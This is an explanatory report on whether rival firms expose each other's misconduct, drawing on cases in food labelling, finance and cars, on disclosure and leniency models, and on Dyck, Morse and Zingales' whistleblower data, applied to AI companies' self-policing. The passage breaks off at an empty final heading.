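# Do rival companies police each other's dangerous conduct? The record in drugs, tobacco, cars and technology, and what it implies for AI companies

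## What it means for one company to police another

A company polices a competitor when it discovers that the competitor is doing something wrong and makes this known to a regulator, a court, an industry body or the public. Many people expect competitors to do this routinely. A rival has the engineers to recognise a defect or a false claim, may well test the other company's products anyway, and can win customers if the truth comes out. In April 2023, for instance, the Chinese car maker Great Wall Motor reported its rival BYD to regulators over fuel vapour from two hybrid models. TechNode's *Great Wall Motor accuses BYD over excess emissions in rare public spat* (2023) treated this as an unusual event.

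The US Supreme Court relied on much the same reasoning in 2014. POM Wonderful, which sells a pomegranate-blueberry juice blend, had sued Coca-Cola, alleging that the name and label of a competing drink led buyers to expect mostly pomegranate and blueberry juice when the bottle held mostly cheaper apple and grape juice. According to Justia's *POM Wonderful LLC v. Coca-Cola Co* (2014), two lower courts rejected the challenge to the name and label because federal food law already governs them, but the Supreme Court reversed and let competitors sue. Part of its argument was that what competitors know about unfair practices could be "far more immediate and accurate" than what officials know, as quoted in McDermott's *Competitors Can Bring Suit Against FDA-Regulated Labels*, a law firm's note on the ruling. An article on the legal site JD Supra gives the example of a flashlight that is dimmer than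 its maker claims, which a competing flashlight maker is the likeliest to discover. Consumer groups also wanted companies to be able to sue. Public Citizen filed a brief supporting POM on behalf of itself and four other organisations, as described in its *POM Wonderful LLC v. Coca-Cola*.

The Court's argument is narrower than it may seem. The justices said competitors know how consumers rely on sales and marketing strategies, but did not find that competitors know about each other's hazards or would report them. They also distinguished the law POM used, which protects commercial interests against unfair competition, from food law, which protects public health and safety.

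Still, the expectation matters most where regulators are weak or slow. POM Wonderful argued in its *Reply Brief for Petitioner* that without private lawsuits, only an "understaffed and underfunded FDA" (the Food and Drug Administration) would police labels. POM had an obvious interest in saying so, but the FDA itself acknowledged that it does not pursue every objectionable label. The gap may be wider in artificial intelligence. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact on AI safety that President Trump called "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized one of its terms as "police yourselves". The pact calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and it refers only vaguely to future laws. If no agency with legal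 powers checks these companies, their competitors are among the few outsiders with the skill to do it.

### What a rival may attack

Companies complain about each other for different reasons, and only some of their complaints protect anyone. Dangerous conduct means conduct that puts users or the public at risk of harm, whether or not it breaks a law, since a company can legally sell a hazardous product if no rule covers the hazard yet.

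Other conduct breaks the law without endangering anyone. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the price arrangement between Sotheby's and Christie's as an example of hidden misconduct. The auction houses' customers stood to lose only money. POM's allegation against Coca-Cola is similar, since a shopper who pays for pomegranate juice and gets apple juice is cheated but not physically harmed.

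Finally, a company may object to conduct that harms only its sales, such as a rival's price cut or a true but unflattering comparison in an advertisement. It can easily present such a complaint as a concern about safety.

Complaints should be sorted by the conduct they attack rather than by motive, because a company that reports a real hazard purely to hurt a competitor has still exposed the hazard. A long record of lawsuits over juice labels and price claims is good evidence that companies fight for their sales, but it does little to show that they would report a danger, particularly one that takes no customers from them.

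### The routes

A company that wants to expose a rival can complain to a regulator, sue, go to an industry body, apply for leniency, publish test results or seek publicity. It can do several of these at once.

The simplest method is to complain to a regulator. The company writes to the agency in charge with what it knows and asks for an investigation. It then loses control of the matter, because the agency's staff decide whether to open a case. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which deals with deceptive advertising, may act only when doing so serves the public interest, and the law review article *False Advertising* (1991) notes that the Commission has "broad discretion" to decide when that is. Competitors cannot sue to enforce US food law themselves.

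Under the Lanham Act, a company can sue a competitor in the US over false or misleading advertising, and a judge decides the case. The Act's false advertising clause covers misstatements about the "nature, characteristics, qualities, or geographic origin" of goods, services or commercial activities (Beebe, 2019). According to an outline on the legal site Mondaq, the company that sues must show a false statement of fact that tends to deceive, affects the decision to buy and is likely to cause injury.

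Suing a rival for false advertising can bring large rewards quickly. Venable's *Advertising Law Tool Kit* (2025), a law firm's guide, lists money damages, lawyers' fees, orders to run corrective advertising, and injunctions that a court can issue within days or weeks. It also warns that these suits often draw counterclaims, so a company whose own advertising is open to challenge has reason to hesitate. The Act covers false statements, so competitors have little to sue over when a company sells a hazardous product without advertising anything about its safety.

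An industry complaint body is funded by an industry to rule on complaints that a member broke the industry's code. The National Advertising Division, a similar body for advertising in the United States, lets one company challenge another's claims without going to court. According to Mondaq's outline, the Division awards no damages. It gets companies to comply mainly by reminding them that it refers those who don't to the FTC, which again has discretion over whether to act.

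AI companies have no settled equivalent, but in September 2026 leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body that would test advanced models before deployment. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the idea to an essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed something like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which US securities brokers regulate themselves. Such a body would give AI companies a way to expose one another's conduct only if members could also bring it complaints about each other.

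A cartel is a group of competitors that secretly agree not to compete, for example on prices. Leniency is a rule that cancels or cuts the fine of a cartel member that reports the cartel, usually the first to do so. The company that applies confesses as well as accuses, and it is rewarded for reporting early, whereas a Lanham Act plaintiff has to win a case. Leniency does not help a company that merely notices a competitor's misconduct from outside, and it does not cover a hazard that one company created alone.

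Companies can also test a rival's product and publish what they find. They can do this even when the rival has broken no law, which makes it the natural way to expose dangers that no rule covers. But they need access to the product, and they need readers to believe a tester that profits from a bad result. The rival can always dispute the method.

The remaining method is publicity, which includes press statements, advertisements, open letters and private conversations with journalists. It works through customers, investors and politicians, and nobody checks the evidence beforehand. But a company that warns shops about a competitor's product may be sued if the warning is false. Venable's guide notes that even e-mails to retailers or distributors can lead to a Lanham Act suit.

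### Three questions about any case

Whether a company protects anyone by exposing a rival depends on whether it could see the rival's conduct, whether it gained by speaking, and whether anyone was obliged to act on what it said. The fraud of Bernard Madoff, a New York fund manager who paid old investors with new investors' money, shows that some of these conditions can hold without the others. The harm was financial, but the case is unusually well documented.

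Companies can see a competitor's products, prices and public claims, but rarely its internal tests or memos. Madoff's competitors could not see his books, but they could see his returns, which held steady whatever the markets did. In the late 1990s Rampart Investment Management, a Boston firm, told its chief investment officer, Harry Markopolos, to try to match them, as Zarroli (2009) reported for the US broadcaster NPR. Markopolos concluded that the returns were impossible, which he says took him four hours in February 2000 (*Timeline of Harry Markopolos' Investigation of Madoff Investment Scheme*). He needed only the published figures and the experience of running a similar business.

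Gain is harder to establish. Rampart wanted a product to compete with Madoff's fund, so it presumably stood to benefit if the fund collapsed. But in his timeline, Markopolos presents the approaches to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of financial markets, as his own. An employee's decision to write to a regulator differs from a company's, because a company has to weigh the customers it might win against the damage a fight might do, including through what the accused might reveal in return.

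Markopolos reported his suspicions to the SEC, which had a duty to act. He sent its Boston office an eight-page document in May 2000 and a longer submission in October 2001. Between the two, the trade magazine *MARHedge* published an article by Michael Ocrant whose headline mentioned sceptics of Madoff's record. Neither the submissions nor the publicity stopped the fraud. Reuters' *Blistering report faults SEC for Madoff misses* (2009) describes the later findings of the SEC's inspector general, David Kotz. He found that complaints went back to 1992, and that the SEC had run five probes and caught Madoff in lies but had never taken the basic steps that would have settled whether the fund was a Ponzi scheme.

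A law requiring the SEC to open a file on every credible complaint might not have changed the outcome, because its staff did open five probes and investigated badly. A useful duty to act has to cover the quality of the investigation. Judges come closest to having such a duty, since they must rule on any suit that a company properly brings. An agency can usually set a complaint aside, and newspaper readers have no duty to the accuser.

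### Why silence goes uncounted

Lawsuits, press statements and agency rulings all leave records. A company that notices a danger in a competitor's product and keeps quiet leaves at most an internal memo, which outsiders see only if a lawsuit exposes it or somebody confesses. Agreements among competitors, written or unwritten, not to reveal a shared hazard or compete on safety leave even less evidence, because the parties have good reason to write down as little as possible.

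Suppose, for example, that historians know of 20 cases in which a company exposed a competitor's dangerous product. If companies had known about 25 such products, they spoke up four times in five, but if they had known about 1,000, they spoke up only one time in fifty. Historians could not tell from the 20 cases alone which rate was correct.

Dyck and colleagues faced a similar problem with corporate fraud and found a way to estimate how much of it goes undetected. The share of companies that commit fraud equals the share caught committing it, divided by the chance that a fraud gets caught. They could count the frauds that came to light. To estimate the chance of detection, they used the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen after the 2001 scandal at its client Enron.

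Andersen had audited about a fifth of large US listed companies, and all of them had to find new auditors. The new auditors had strong reasons to look hard for fraud, as did journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls). The economists counted frauds that had begun before the scandal and compared how often they came to light at former Andersen clients and at other companies. If the two groups had committed fraud equally often before the scandal, any difference reflects the extra scrutiny.

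Their best estimate was that only about a third of frauds are detected in normal times (95% confidence interval 24% to 45%). The true share is likely to be lower still, since even the extra scrutiny probably missed some frauds. The method assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other auditors' clients, and the paper cites earlier comparisons of audit quality to support this. The frauds are also only alleged, and the companies settled the cases out of court.

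This figure covers securities fraud at large companies. It does not carry over to dangerous products or measure how often competitors knew. A similar estimate of how often competitors stay silent would need an unexpected event that opened the private files of many companies at once, whether or not anyone suspected them. Lawsuits mostly open the files of companies already in trouble, so the silences historians know about come disproportionately from industries where the harm grew large enough that people sued.

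Some complaints to regulators also never become public. The Washington Times (2009) reported that the SEC received six substantive complaints about Madoff between 1992 and December 2008, when he confessed. The number is public because the inspector general went through the SEC's files after the confession. If Madoff had kept the scheme going, the complaints might still be unknown, and a historian might have concluded that nobody in the business had complained to the regulator. A list of famous cases leaves out both the companies that kept quiet and those that complained without result, so even a long list cannot give the rate at which companies expose one another.

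## Why a company exposes a rival, copies it or keeps quiet: theory and laboratory experiments

Economists have studied this choice mostly in other settings, such as lawyers arguing before a judge or members of a price cartel deciding whether to confess. None of the models below describes a company reporting a competitor's dangerous product, but each gives conditions under which an interested party speaks up, and we can ask whether those conditions hold between competitors.

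### When conflicting interests bring out the truth

The best-known argument for trusting interested parties comes from Milgrom and Roberts (1985), *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*. They asked whether competition among such parties brings out all the relevant information when a decision maker, such as a regulator, depends on them for evidence. The parties can hide evidence but cannot falsify it (Beniers, Dur and Swank 2003, *Sequential Advocacy*).

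Competition may not be necessary for disclosure if the regulator is well informed and suspicious. Suppose the regulator knows that a manufacturer has tested its product and obtained a safety score from 1 to 10. A manufacturer with a 10 publishes it. The regulator can then infer that a silent manufacturer scored 9 or less, so one with a 9 publishes too, and so on down the scale until silence means a 1. This works only if the regulator knows that the test exists, what scores were possible and what the manufacturer wants it to believe. Outsiders rarely know this much about a company's internal tests.

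A less sophisticated regulator learns only what somebody shows it. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition is not generally enough to inform such a regulator, but it can help if the parties' interests conflict sharply. Any evidence that hurts one party then helps another, so somebody always wants to produce it.

Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, modelled parties for whom one's gain is exactly the other's loss. The parties choose which tests to run in front of the decision maker. If there are only two possibilities, say safe or dangerous, the truth comes out in every equilibrium (a set of choices that no party would change on its own) unless both parties are indifferent to what information emerges. With more possibilities, the result also requires a condition on the parties' payoffs, which Ravindran and Cui say most zero-sum preferences satisfy.

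Competing companies meet these conditions only some of the time. A car maker whose fuel tanks don't catch fire gains from showing that a rival's do. But if both buy the same faulty tank from one supplier, both lose when the regulator finds out, so neither wants to produce the evidence. Adding a third maker that uses the same tank doesn't help, because it has the same reason to keep quiet.

Searching for evidence also costs money. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, compared hiring one investigator to examine both sides of a question with hiring two who each argue one side. As Beniers and colleagues describe the model, the decision maker can tie pay only to the final decision, because nobody can verify how hard an investigator worked. A lone investigator therefore has little reason to examine both sides. If the search finds evidence both for and against a change, the two cancel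 out, and the investigator earns no more than if it had found nothing.

Suppose, for illustration, that a search on either side costs K and finds evidence 40% of the time, and that a lone investigator earns a fee whenever the decision departs from the status quo. The investigator earns the fee 40% of the time by searching one side, and 48% of the time (2 × 0.4 × 0.6) by searching both, since exactly one search must then succeed. Because the second search adds only 8 percentage points, the fee must be at least 12.5K to make it worthwhile. The investigator then collects 6K on average for work that costs 2K.

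Two advocates are much cheaper. Each wins only if her own search succeeds and her opponent's fails, which happens 24% of the time, and she never wins without searching. A fee of about 4.2K for winning is therefore enough to make her search, and together the advocates collect 2K on average, which equals the cost of their searches.

A company that sells a safer product resembles one of these advocates, because it wins customers if the regulator acts. The analogy requires that somebody gains from each side of the question, which isn't the case when every company in an industry shares a hazard. The version that Beniers and colleagues analyse also assumes that advocates cannot forge or conceal what they find, but companies can conceal their findings.

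### What speaking costs

A company that presents evidence usually has to pay lawyers and may reveal trade secrets. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) showed that adding informants can backfire when disclosure has such costs. In the model, each party may or may not hold evidence about the same fact, and a party that holds some can show it or pretend to have none. If showing and hiding are both free, each party follows the same rule as it would alone, however many others there are, but costs change this.

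Suppose a company wants a regulator to believe a claim. The regulator will be 60% confident in the claim if the company shares its evidence and 50% confident if it stays silent. The company gains 1 unit for each percentage point of confidence and loses 10 units by speaking, so speaking and silence are both worth 50. Now suppose a second informant also informs the regulator. The company trusts its own evidence, so it expects anything else the regulator learns to move the regulator's confidence towards 60% on average. If it expects the second informant to raise confidence from 50% to 55%, silence is worth 55 and speaking is still worth 50, so the company keeps quiet.

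The opposite happens when hiding evidence costs money. Suppose the truth would leave the regulator at 50%, while silence would leave it at 60% but bring 10 in expected penalties. Hiding and speaking are then both worth 50, so the company is again undecided. With a second informant, silence would leave the regulator closer to the truth, say at 55%. Hiding is then worth 45 and speaking is still worth 50, so the company speaks.

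When speaking is expensive, adding a second informant can leave a regulator worse off, even if the two informants have conflicting interests. This differs slightly from ordinary free-riding, in which people leave a shared task to others, because it also happens between parties that want opposite decisions.

Kartik and colleagues illustrate the cost of hiding evidence with a case from the car industry. In January 2015 the US road safety regulator fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years. Such penalties should work better when several companies hold evidence about the same hazard, because each company's disclosure makes hiding less attractive to the others. But Honda's duty concerned claims about its own cars. A company that knows about a competitor's hazard usually bears the costs of speaking and none of the costs of hiding, and in that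 situation each company is less likely to speak when more of them know.

Retaliation, through countersuits or revelations about the accuser, is probably the biggest risk of exposing a rival. Firms in the same industry also share a reputation. Customers who learn that one maker cheated may start to distrust the others, as happened to other German car makers after Volkswagen's emissions scandal. An accuser whose product closely resembles its rival's therefore risks losing customers too.

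### Copying the misconduct

The models so far leave out a rival's option of copying the misconduct. Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, argued that competition spreads misconduct whenever misconduct cuts costs. He assumes that business owners value behaving ethically but, as with most goods, want less of it when they are poorer. If one firm hires children because they are cheaper and lowers its price, its competitors earn less and become less willing to give up income for ethics. In a very competitive market, those that still refuse to hire children go out of business.

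A firm's incentive to report bribery depends on whether the bribe leaves it worse off. If an official demands a bribe for a permit the firm is entitled to anyway, the firm has a reason to complain. If an official takes a bribe to reduce the firm's import tariff, both gain and neither goes to the police. The firm can then undercut importers that pay the full tariff, and they must bribe too or lose their customers.

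Those honest importers could report the bribe instead. Shleifer discusses consumer pressure, moral persuasion and government regulation as remedies, and expects each to struggle against strong competition, but he does not consider reporting by competitors. His examples suggest why such reporting might be rare. A firm can copy its competitor immediately and without anyone's permission, while exposing the competitor works only if an official acts. Shleifer notes that in some countries senior officials auction off the jobs that allow bribe-taking, so an importer's complaint could easily reach someone who profits from the arrangement.

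Shleifer still expects competition to improve conduct in the long run, because it makes societies richer, and richer societies pay more for ethical behaviour. Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, dispute his short-run argument. They show that intense competition does not erode the ethics of suppliers who judge actions by their consequences and remain profitable. They allow that it may lower the standards of highly ethical suppliers and non-profit organisations, which are presumably the most willing to report a danger without gaining from it.

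The two papers disagree about how much misconduct competition produces. Either way, a company that has copied a competitor's misconduct is unlikely to expose that competitor, because an investigation of one would probably extend to the other.

### Complaints that raise a competitor's costs

Some companies complain because the remedy would hurt their competitors more than themselves. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) compared this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss to drive others out. Raising competitors' costs requires no such loss, and it is profitable even if the competitors survive, because firms with higher costs produce less and the price goes up. One possible method they mention is a mandatory product standard, which can shut out competitors while costing the firm that wanted it almost nothing.

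Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. The strategy is profitable if it raises the price the dominant firm can charge for its current output by more than it raises that firm's average cost. If the fringe's marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) goes up by Δ, the price goes up by

Δ / (1 + ε / ((1 − σ) ε_s))

where σ is the dominant firm's market share. The elasticities ε and ε_s measure how strongly customers and fringe firms respond to price, as the percentage change in quantity for a 1% change in price. Suppose the dominant firm has half the market, ε is 1 and ε_s is 2. The price then rises by half of Δ. A safety standard that adds $10 per unit to the small firms' costs lets the dominant firm charge $5 more, so it gains as long as complying costs it less than $5 per unit.

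This calculation doesn't depend on whether the small firms' products are dangerous. The dominant firm earns the same $5 from a needed standard as from a pointless one, so its profit is little help in judging whether its complaint is true. If anything, a true complaint is the better investment, because regulators usually ask for evidence and a company that already makes the safer product pays the least under a stricter rule. The company with the most to gain from a standard may therefore be one that solved the safety problem earlier and knows it well.

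Such a company has no reason to mention hazards that its own products share, and it may ask for a stricter rule than the hazard justifies if the extra strictness falls on others. A regulator can catch an overly strict proposal by checking the hazard and the proposed rule separately, but checking complaints will not uncover a hazard that nobody complained about.

### A worked example

Suppose, for example, that a company exposes a competitor and immediately gains 100 from the customers it wins. The competitor then retaliates, which costs the company 30 in every later year. Let the yearly discount factor d be the value today of one unit of money received a year from now. The total cost of the retaliation, valued today, is then 30d + 30d² + 30d³ + … = 30d/(1 − d).

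Silence is more profitable when the future loss exceeds 100, which happens when d is above 100/130, or about 0.77. The loss is 270 at d = 0.9, so the company stays silent, but only 30 at d = 0.5, so it exposes its rival. In general, if exposing a rival earns G now and retaliation costs R in each later year, silence is more profitable when d exceeds G/(G + R).

| What changes | Gain now | Yearly cost of retaliation | Silence pays when d is above | Choice at d = 0.9 |
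|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 30 | 0.77 | Silent |
| The scandal also costs the accuser 40 through shared reputation | 60 | 30 | 0.67 | Silent |
| Five competitors divide the customers equally | 20 | 30 | 0.40 | Silent |
| A regulator pays a reward of 200 | 300 | 30 | 0.91 | Speaks |
| The accuser is a new entrant with little to hide | 100 | 5 | 0.95 | Speaks |

If the loss through shared reputation exceeds 100, the company stays silent whatever the value of d. An entrant always speaks if it has nothing to hide and no other dealings that the accused company could disrupt.

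The discount factor d depends on interest rates and on how likely the two companies are to keep competing, because retaliation hurts only while they do. If a company values a dollar next year at 95 cents today and sees an 80% chance each year that both will still be in the market, its effective d is 0.76, just low enough for it to speak. Accusations should therefore be more common from companies that are failing or leaving the business, and less common in stable industries where the same few firms compete year after year.

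Two firms with d = 0.9 that each know something damaging about the other can keep quiet for decades without ever agreeing to do so or discussing it. Their silence is therefore very hard to tell apart from an unwritten understanding.

Silence is harder to maintain among more firms in one way. If ten companies decide independently and each has a 90% chance of keeping quiet, the chance that all ten do is only about 35%. But they probably don't decide independently. A company gains less from exposing a rival when more competitors share the customers, while the retaliation still falls on whoever spoke. Kartik and colleagues' result implies that a company has a further reason to hold back if it expects others to come forward.

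The example assumes that the accused company retaliates year after year, even though retaliating hurts it too. If the accuser doubts this, the threat is less of a deterrent. The laboratory evidence suggests the threat can be credible, since people will pay to punish someone who has cheated them.

### How leniency divides a cartel

A cartel member faces an extreme version of the problem, because without leniency it would be fined along with the rest if it reported the cartel. Daimler escaped a fine over an emissions agreement among German car makers through leniency, because it had reported the agreement.

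In *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, a laboratory experiment by Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2012), two players form a cartel. Each round, the authority has a 10% chance of discovering the cartel and fining each player 200. If one player reports, that player pays nothing and the partner pays 200. If both report at the same time, each pays 100.

A player who believes the partner is about to report should report too, because staying silent costs 200 and reporting costs 100. If the partner is certain to stay silent, reporting saves an expected fine of only 20 and ends a profitable arrangement. A cartel can therefore survive under leniency as long as its members trust one another, but suspicion may be enough to end it.

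Leniency also protects members who cheat. A member that secretly cuts its price below the agreed level takes customers from its partners but remains liable for the fine if the cartel comes to light later. With leniency, it can cut its price and report the cartel at the same time. Economists have also identified a risk that leniency could help hold a cartel together, because reporting gives members a cheap way to punish cheats.

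### What happened in the laboratory

Bigoni and colleagues ran their experiment in Stockholm and Rome in 2007 with 390 participants, who earned about €25 each on average. Players were paired anonymously. Each represented a firm and chose a price from 0 to 12. Each earned 100 if both charged 3, the competitive price, and 180 if both charged 9. If one charged 7 and the other charged 9, the first earned 296 and the second earned 20.

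Before setting prices, the players could agree to open a window on their screens and negotiate a common price, which counted as forming a cartel. They could report the cartel secretly before learning their partner's price, or publicly after learning it. Each pair had an 85% chance of staying together for the next round. Some groups played with no cartel law, some with fines alone, some with leniency, and some with a system that paid a lone reporter the partner's fine of 200.

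| | No cartel law | Fines only | Leniency | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in a cartel, average round | 96% | 58% | 26% | 23% |
| Cartels reported by a member, per round | Not possible | 9% | 51% | 94% |
| Members who undercut the agreed price | 56% | 42% | 37% | 78% |
| Average price inside cartels | 4.97 | 6.14 | 7.02 | 5.34 |
| Average price overall | 4.92 | 5.35 | 4.85 | 3.97 |

Leniency cut the number of cartels by more than half compared with fines alone. Of the players who undercut the agreed price, 70% also secretly reported the cartel under leniency, compared with 0.2% under fines alone. Such betrayals seem to have destroyed trust permanently. Under fines alone, players immediately re-formed close to 40% of convicted cartels, but under leniency they almost never did so after a partner had cheated and reported.

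Consumers gained little, however, because the cartels that did form charged more, which left average prices under leniency almost the same as with no cartel law. The cartel average of 7.02 overstates the increase somewhat, because a cartel ended when a cheat reported it, so the price war that followed was not counted. But cheating was also less common, probably because players learned that it led to a long price war.

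Under plain fines, reporting cost the reporter 200, yet 29% of players whose partner had cheated reported anyway. Bigoni and colleagues tested whether players were reporting strategically by running a version in which nobody met the same partner twice, so punishing a cheat could not improve later rounds. Players punished cheats more often in that version, in 32% of cases against 20% in the comparable sessions, so they seem to have wanted to punish for its own sake.

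The threat of exposure then helped to keep cartels together. When the researchers removed the option to report in another version, the average cartel price fell from 5.03 to 3.55. Players who could expose each other used that power to enforce their collusion, so competitors who have it do not always police each other.

The experiment also tests the worked example. A player who undercut a price of 9 gained 116 at once (296 − 180). If the partner then charged the competitive price for as long as they stayed together, the first player lost 80 in each later round. With an 85% chance of another round, the expected loss was 80 × 0.85/0.15, or about 453, so undercutting should have been unprofitable. Yet with no cartel law, more than half of cartel members undercut the agreed price. Either the players were less patient than the formula assumes, or they did not trust their partners to keep to the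 agreement. Real companies may likewise break a silence that would be more profitable to keep, although they are probably less impulsive, because they have lawyers and boards, while the students had 30 seconds to choose a price.

Earlier experiments had mixed results. By Bigoni and colleagues' account, Apesteguia, Dufwenberg and Selten (2007) had three sellers play a single round and found that leniency deterred cartels, but that rewards did not deter more of them. Hinloopen and Soetevent (2008) kept the same three players together throughout and found fewer cartels and lower prices under leniency, but no drop in the share of cartels that re-formed after a conviction. Their players could not report before seeing each other's prices. That may explain why the results differ from those of the later experiment, where mostly secret reports destroyed trust. The finding that leniency reduces the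 number of cartels looks fairly solid, but its effect on prices looks much less certain.

Rewards had the strongest effect. Players formed 120 cartels under the reward rule and reported 118 of them in the first round. Average prices fell to 3.97, significantly below those with no cartel law. However, players attempted to form cartels somewhat more often than under leniency, and many apparently did so to trap their partner and collect the reward. No pair used the obvious trick of taking turns to report. A regulator that paid companies to expose each other would have to guard against both entrapment and turn-taking.

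The players in these games were students, and the rules were simplified. Players could exchange only numbers when they negotiated. Bigoni and colleagues cite work showing that free conversation makes collusion more stable, partly because people can threaten each other. The fine was also the same however long the cartel lasted, which they list as a drawback because real fines usually grow with time and profits. *How the design of cartel fines affects prices* (Engilbertsson, Onderstal and Treuren, 2025) is one of the later laboratory studies that focus on the design of fines.

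The more important simplification for dangerous conduct is that every report led to a conviction. The US securities regulator received several substantive complaints about Madoff and still missed the fraud. In the worked example, a reward of 200 persuades the patient company to speak because it expects to gain 300 in total, slightly more than the 270 it will lose to retaliation. If the regulator acts on only three complaints in ten and the company gains nothing from the rest, its expected gain drops to 90 and it keeps quiet.

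## How often rivals bring wrongdoing to light: counts and statistical studies

If the models are right that companies often do better by staying silent, competitors should seldom reveal misconduct. One way to check is to collect known cases of corporate wrongdoing and find out who first revealed each one. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010) did this for securities fraud, in which a company misleads its investors. Of the 152 frauds revealed by someone other than the company's management or board, clients or competitors revealed 7, or 4.6%.

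### How the economists identified the first revealer

The economists started from shareholder lawsuits. When a large US company's share price falls sharply, specialist law firms sue almost automatically, so a fraud that mattered to investors was unlikely to escape a suit. Of 2,171 suits from 1996 to 2004, 501 concerned US companies with at least $750 million in assets. From these, they dropped suits that judges had dismissed, suits that settled for less than $3 million, and suits about the conduct of banks or analysts rather than the company itself. They also dropped 14 cases in which the company could not have known that its optimistic forecast was wrong. This left 216 alleged frauds.

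They then read about 800 news articles per case, from three months before the alleged fraud began until the settlement. A law student and at least one of the economists coded each case independently, and a year later the economists recoded them all without looking at the first results. They credited whoever set the scandal in motion, which was not always the person the press celebrated. For Enron they chose the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, although newspapers had called an employee, Sherron Watkins, the whistleblower. Share prices fell by about 20% on average in the two days around the dates they chose, which suggests that they usually found the right moment.

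Short sellers were harder to identify because they have reasons to hide their role in spreading bad news. If short selling in the three months before the news was far above its level in the previous year, the economists credited a short seller instead of whoever had spoken publicly. This rule cut the cases credited to clients or competitors from nine to seven.

| Who first revealed the fraud | Cases | Share of the 152 | Share weighted by settlements and fines | Median settlement and fines |
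|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% | 16.8% | $36.3m |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14.5% | 13.9% | $25.0m |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8% | 15.9% | $37.3m |
| Media | 20 | 13.2% | 23.5% | $145.5m |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13.2% | 9.3% | $45.0m |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% | 7.4% | $16.5m |
| SEC | 10 | 6.6% | 5.7% | $21.8m |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 4.6% | 1.8% | $7.0m |
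| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% | 3.5% | $28.0m |
| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% | 2.3% | $26.0m |
| All | 152 | 100% | 100% | $34.0m |

Clients and competitors mostly revealed small cases. The median settlement in those cases was about a fifth of the overall median, and the companies exposed were smaller too, with median assets of $2.8 billion against $4.3 billion. Clients or competitors were the first to reveal the wrongdoing in four (3.6%) of the 112 cases where the economists were most confident about who came first.

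Seven cases are too few for reliable comparisons between industries or periods. None of the seven is among the 17 healthcare frauds, but there was a 43% chance of that if the seven had been spread at random among the 152. All seven ended before July 2002, when Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened the rules on auditing and company accounts. Since 38 of the 152 frauds ended later, the chance of that pattern arising at random is about 13%, which is weak evidence that competitors became less likely to expose fraud.

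### How many of the seven were competitors

Dyck and colleagues counted clients and competitors together, in a category that their list of definitions calls "clients & suppliers". *Internet Appendix for “Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?”* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) credits customers with exposing one of the seven frauds in this category, at Bank One, which charged late fees on its First USA credit card without proper controls on how it recorded payments. Many cardholders complained to the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, which forced the bank to disclose the trouble. Competitors therefore revealed at most six of the 152 frauds.

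The count could also miss competitors who secretly tipped off reporters. When a newspaper article gave no source, the economists credited the newspaper. They concede that an employee may sometimes have been the source, but a competitor could have been too.

One case shows how hard it is to tell whether a rival helped expose an alleged fraud. In November 1996 Ascend Communications, a network equipment maker, announced that it would ship a 56K modem in January, ahead of a competitor that had just announced its own. Two days after the alleged fraud began, Herb Greenberg of the *San Francisco Chronicle* pointed out that Ascend's chip supplier, Rockwell, had promised only samples for January and that shipments might not start until summer. The competitor knew enough to doubt Ascend's claim and stood to lose sales because of it, but the economists credited the newspaper. Greenberg may have had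 help from the competitor or may simply have read Rockwell's announcement.

The count could also miss competitors whose early complaints worked. If a complaint stopped a fraud before investors lost much, there would have been no $3 million settlement to bring the case into the sample. The sample also leaves out small companies and private ones. Competitors may well speak up more often about those, since the seven known cases tend to involve the smaller companies in the sample.

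### Cases that involved danger

According to Dyck and colleagues, 35% of the frauds in the earlier sample consisted of hiding another breach of the law, and a few concerned safety.

In 1998 maintenance workers at America West Airlines filed an unusually high number of complaints with the safety hotline of the Federal Aviation Administration, the US air safety regulator. They had their own interest in complaining, because they were negotiating with the airline over its use of outside contractors. The regulator put the airline on a watch list and fined it $5 million. At the power company Northeast Utilities, an engineer named George Galatis exposed a problem, and his colleagues shunned him. He later said he would not do it again. The drug maker Bristol Myers Squibb itself revealed the problem with its blood pressure drug Vanlev in March 2002, when it withdrew its application to sell the drug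 because of potentially deadly side effects in the throat. Shareholders alleged that it had known the trial results since the previous September.

The economists did not credit a competitor in any of these three cases. Three cases are too few to establish a rate, but in each one the evidence was inside the company, in maintenance work, plant safety or trial results. Other airlines, power companies and drug makers would have struggled to see it, however much they stood to gain.

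### Adding the frauds nobody caught

The later study by Dyck and colleagues used the fall of Arthur Andersen to estimate how many frauds escape detection. Their best estimate, that about a third come to light, averages two measures based on accounting problems. For securities fraud in general, which is closer to what the earlier study counted, they put the share at 47%. At these rates, the 216 known frauds imply roughly 460 to 650 in total, and the seven that clients or competitors revealed make up between 1% and 1.5% of that total. The true share is probably lower, since both detection estimates are upper limits.

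They also estimated that 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year (95% confidence interval 7% to 14%). At that rate, an industry of ten large companies would have one offender at any given time, on average, so competitors had misconduct to report. It is unclear how much of it they noticed, because false accounts are harder to see from outside than a defective product.

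### What moved other people to speak

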